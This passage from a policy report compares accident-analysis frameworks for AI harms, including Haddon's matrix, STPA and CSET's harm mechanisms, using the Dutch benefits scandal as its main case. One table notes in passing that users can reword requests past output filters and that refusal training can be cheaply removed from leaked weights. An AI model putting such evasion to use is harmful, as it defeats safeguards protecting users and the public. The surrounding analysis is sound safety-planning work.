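In a matrix for an AI failure, pressure from competitors would usually appear in only one cell, the one for the social environment before the event, but it can affect every other cell. A company that fears a rival may test its model for less time, employ fewer people to monitor it, and be slower to tell regulators when something goes wrong.

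The matrix has no arrows to show that one entry contributes to the others. Naumann and colleagues show such connections with diagrams of feedback loops. In one example, more driving brings in more fuel tax, governments spend the money on wider roads, and wider roads lead to more driving. Two AI developers can form a similar loop if each shortens its testing because the other did.

Competition can keep both developers from testing for longer, though the matrix makes this look like a step either could take immediately. Suppose each would earn $1 billion if they launched at the same time, but a developer that tested for three months longer than its rival would lose $400 million of sales to it. If each values its own extra safety at $100 million, neither will choose to test longer. A rule requiring both to do so would leave each $100 million better off.

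An analyst can partly make up for this by marking every measure that would put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't take it too. A planner would then know which measures a company can be expected to take on its own and which need a rule that also covers its rivals.

### Who has to act

Haddon's matrix has no column for the developer. In the matrix for the Cruise crash, the company's software goes under the harm agent and its dealings with regulators go under the social environment, while the injured pedestrian has a whole column. A reader could easily pay more attention to what she did than to what Cruise did, which is the habit Haddon wanted to break.

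*Safety at the edge* gives a more favorable account of the matrix, describing it as a way to identify "actors and their responsibilities". This is partly true of an ordinary crash, where the driver appears in the host column and can also act, for example by slowing down. But an entry such as "worn brakes" doesn't show whether the owner, the garage or the manufacturer should act.

Runyan and Baker point out that Haddon expected change to come from any of several groups, including engineers and policymakers as well as doctors. This view is good for finding options, but when several people could act, each may leave it to the others.

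One remedy is to add a column for the developer. Precedents include the management culture column that Murray and colleagues describe and Derakhshani and colleagues' column for structure and organisation. But an AI developer chooses the training data, the product's design and the release date, so its column would include most of what belongs under the harm agent.

Naming a responsible party for each measure avoids this. Some investigators already do something similar with AcciMap, a method that charts the causes of an accident at several levels of a system. Its current guidelines include an "ActorMap" of the people and organisations involved, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*. The table applies this idea to the Dutch case, treating the demand sent to one family as the event.

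| Row | Measure | Who would act | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Leave nationality out of the risk score | Tax authority | Data protection authority |
| Before | Compare error rates between groups every year | Tax authority | Parliament |
| During | Require evidence about the family itself before demanding money | Tax officials | Courts, if the family appeals |
| During | Pause collection while a family appeals | Parliament, by changing the law | Courts |
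| After | Compensate parents and children | Finance ministry | Courts |

The tax authority or its staff would be responsible for three of the five measures, all of them against the authority's own errors, so it matters a great deal who checks. A list of measures without names would hide this problem. In the last row, a court has already had to step in. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a ruling published in November 2026 that holds the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

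Naming somebody doesn't make them act, either. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* lists ways institutions resist demands to act, including denying responsibility, playing down the harm and delaying. Even a willing organisation can do the job badly, as the finance ministry reportedly did when it compensated the wrong parents. Each entry therefore needs a deadline, and whoever checks the entry needs the power to enforce it.

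### Haddon's ten strategies applied to AI

Haddon's ten strategies for dealing with a hazard are easier to apply to AI than the columns of his matrix, because nobody has to decide who the host is. Runyan and Baker value the first strategy, preventing the creation of a hazard, because it makes people ask whether something they take for granted needs to exist. Their examples include dangerous toys and all-terrain vehicles.

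Most of the AI measures in the table come from Bernardi and colleagues. The last column shows where the comparison with Haddon's hazards is forced.

| Haddon's strategy | Proposal or practice for advanced AI | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the creation of the hazard | Refrain from building systems with certain dangerous abilities | Well, though another developer may build them |
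| Reduce the amount of the hazard | Remove a model's knowledge of virology | Forced: ability isn't a single quantity like speed, and the same knowledge helps people fight disease |
| Prevent its release | Keep the model on the company's servers and guard its weights against theft | Well, but a single leak can be permanent |
| Change the rate or spread of its release | Release the model to a few users first, then gradually to more | Well |
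| Separate people from it in time or space | Keep AI out of certain high-stakes decisions until it has proved trustworthy | Fairly well, if officials don't use it informally |
| Put a barrier in between | Filter what users ask and what the model answers | Forced: users can reword a request until the filter misses it |
| Change its basic qualities | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Partly: people who have the weights can cheaply remove this training |
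| Make people or things more resistant | Repair weak points in software before attackers use AI to find them | Well for software, less well for people, who can't be patched |
| Begin to counter the damage | Rehearse restarting the power grid after a cyberattack | Well, if enough people and equipment are left |
| Repair and rehabilitate | Rerun an election spoiled by AI-generated fakes | Forced: a new vote doesn't remove the false beliefs |

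The biggest difference between AI and a physical hazard is that AI can be copied. The energy in a moving car is gone once the car has stopped, but a thief who steals a model's weights can run the model on many computers at once and pass the weights on. This makes measures that prevent release especially valuable for AI, since a release may be impossible to reverse.

They may also stop working as AI gets cheaper to develop. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at this rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million to match after four years and $100,000 after eight. Holding back a dangerous model could still give people several years to repair software and rehearse for attacks.

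Making AI systems less capable would not prevent all of the harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. For example, the Dutch tax authority did enormous damage with a system far less capable than a modern chatbot.

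### Three other methods on the Dutch case

Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), focuses on control more than on chains of causes. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, diagram who controls what, and then look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because it is wrong, missing, badly timed, or too long or too short.

Failures in the Dutch case can be classified without a date on which the harm happened. Demanding money without good evidence is a wrong action. Failing to pause collection during an appeal would be a missing action. Cancelling the demand after a family has sold its home would be a badly timed action, and sending wrongful demands for six years is an action that went on far too long.

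Dobbe applies another part of Leveson's theory to the scandal. To control something safely, a person or machine needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, accurate information, and a model of how its actions will affect whatever it controls. The Dutch system could affect families, but it used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not account for how a false accusation would affect them. Dobbe argues that accounting for those effects would have led designers to rule out unjustified accusations and give families a proper way to contest them. However, this argument is easier to make after the scandal than before it.

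Two studies suggest that the method can also help before harm occurs. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA for AI and found that it can detect possible sources of harm in both development and operation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. STPA would have less of an advantage over Haddon's matrix, which also gives people a structure.

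STPA is better than the matrix at showing who must act, because every control action in the diagram belongs to somebody. But it takes much more work. *A hybrid STAMP-fuzzy DEMATEL-ISM approach*, a study of building collapses in China, warns that the accident model behind STPA takes a lot of expertise and time to apply and lacks ready-made categories for comparing large numbers of accidents.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a much quicker method. They divide the path to harm into development, diffusion (the spread of an AI system to its users), use, initial harm and impact. Society can avoid a dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the impact. They count a use as an "accident" if it has "a concerning likelihood of causing unintentional harm", so an accident in their sense can be foreseeable.

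For a Dutch family, the use is an official relying on the risk score, the initial harm is the false demand, and the impact is the debt and perhaps the loss of a home. Parliament could avoid the use by banning such scores from decisions about benefits. Auditors could defend against the initial harm by checking each decision before a demand goes out. Officials could remedy the impact by cancelling the debt before the family has to sell anything. Separating the initial harm from the impact is helpful because a family is unlikely to lose its home over a false demand that officials withdraw within a week.

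These three headings are close to Haddon's rows, but they apply only after a system exists and has spread. Leaving nationality out of the score is one of the most obvious measures, but it belongs to the earlier development step, so an analyst who used only "avoid, defend and remedy" could miss it.

Hoffmann worked from recorded cases instead. After studying more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann identified six mechanisms of harm:

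- harm by design, where the developer means the system to do harm
- misuse by somebody other than the developer
- attacks on an AI system
- AI failures, including biased output
- failures of human oversight
- integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in an unsuitable setting

The Dutch scandal could involve at least the last three, and each suggests a different remedy. For biased output, Hoffmann recommends a complaints procedure in which a person reviews the decision. For integration harm, the remedy is to assess the likely effects on people before using the system.

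A British case shows how human oversight can fail. Voice recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspected cheating. Human reviewers still classified more than half of those tests as invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Reviewers who looked at one recording at a time could miss that the software was flagging nearly everybody, which a simple count would have shown. Dutch officials could have used the same kind of count to compare families with one and two nationalities.

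The six mechanisms are also useful for statistics. Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failures. Another 48 had too little information to tell harm by design from misuse. Hoffmann treats harm as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, but accepts that many cases involve negligence or recklessness. If Dutch officials deliberately treated dual nationality as suspicious, an analyst could reasonably argue that the case was harm by design.

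| Method | Works without a distinct event | Shows who must act | Suits counting causes across many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haddon's matrix | Poorly | Only if the analyst adds names | Only if everyone uses the same rows and columns |
| STPA | Yes | Yes | Poorly |
| Avoid, defend and remedy | Partly, since the analyst must choose an initial harm | No | Poorly |
| CSET's six mechanisms | No | Partly, by separating developers from users and attackers | Yes, if the facts are known |

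An authority with thousands of complaints about a scoring system could first sort them by CSET's mechanisms, then apply STPA, which takes longer, to the largest group. A school choosing a chatbot probably doesn't have time for an STPA, but its staff could fill in Haddon's matrix in an afternoon and write a name beside each measure.
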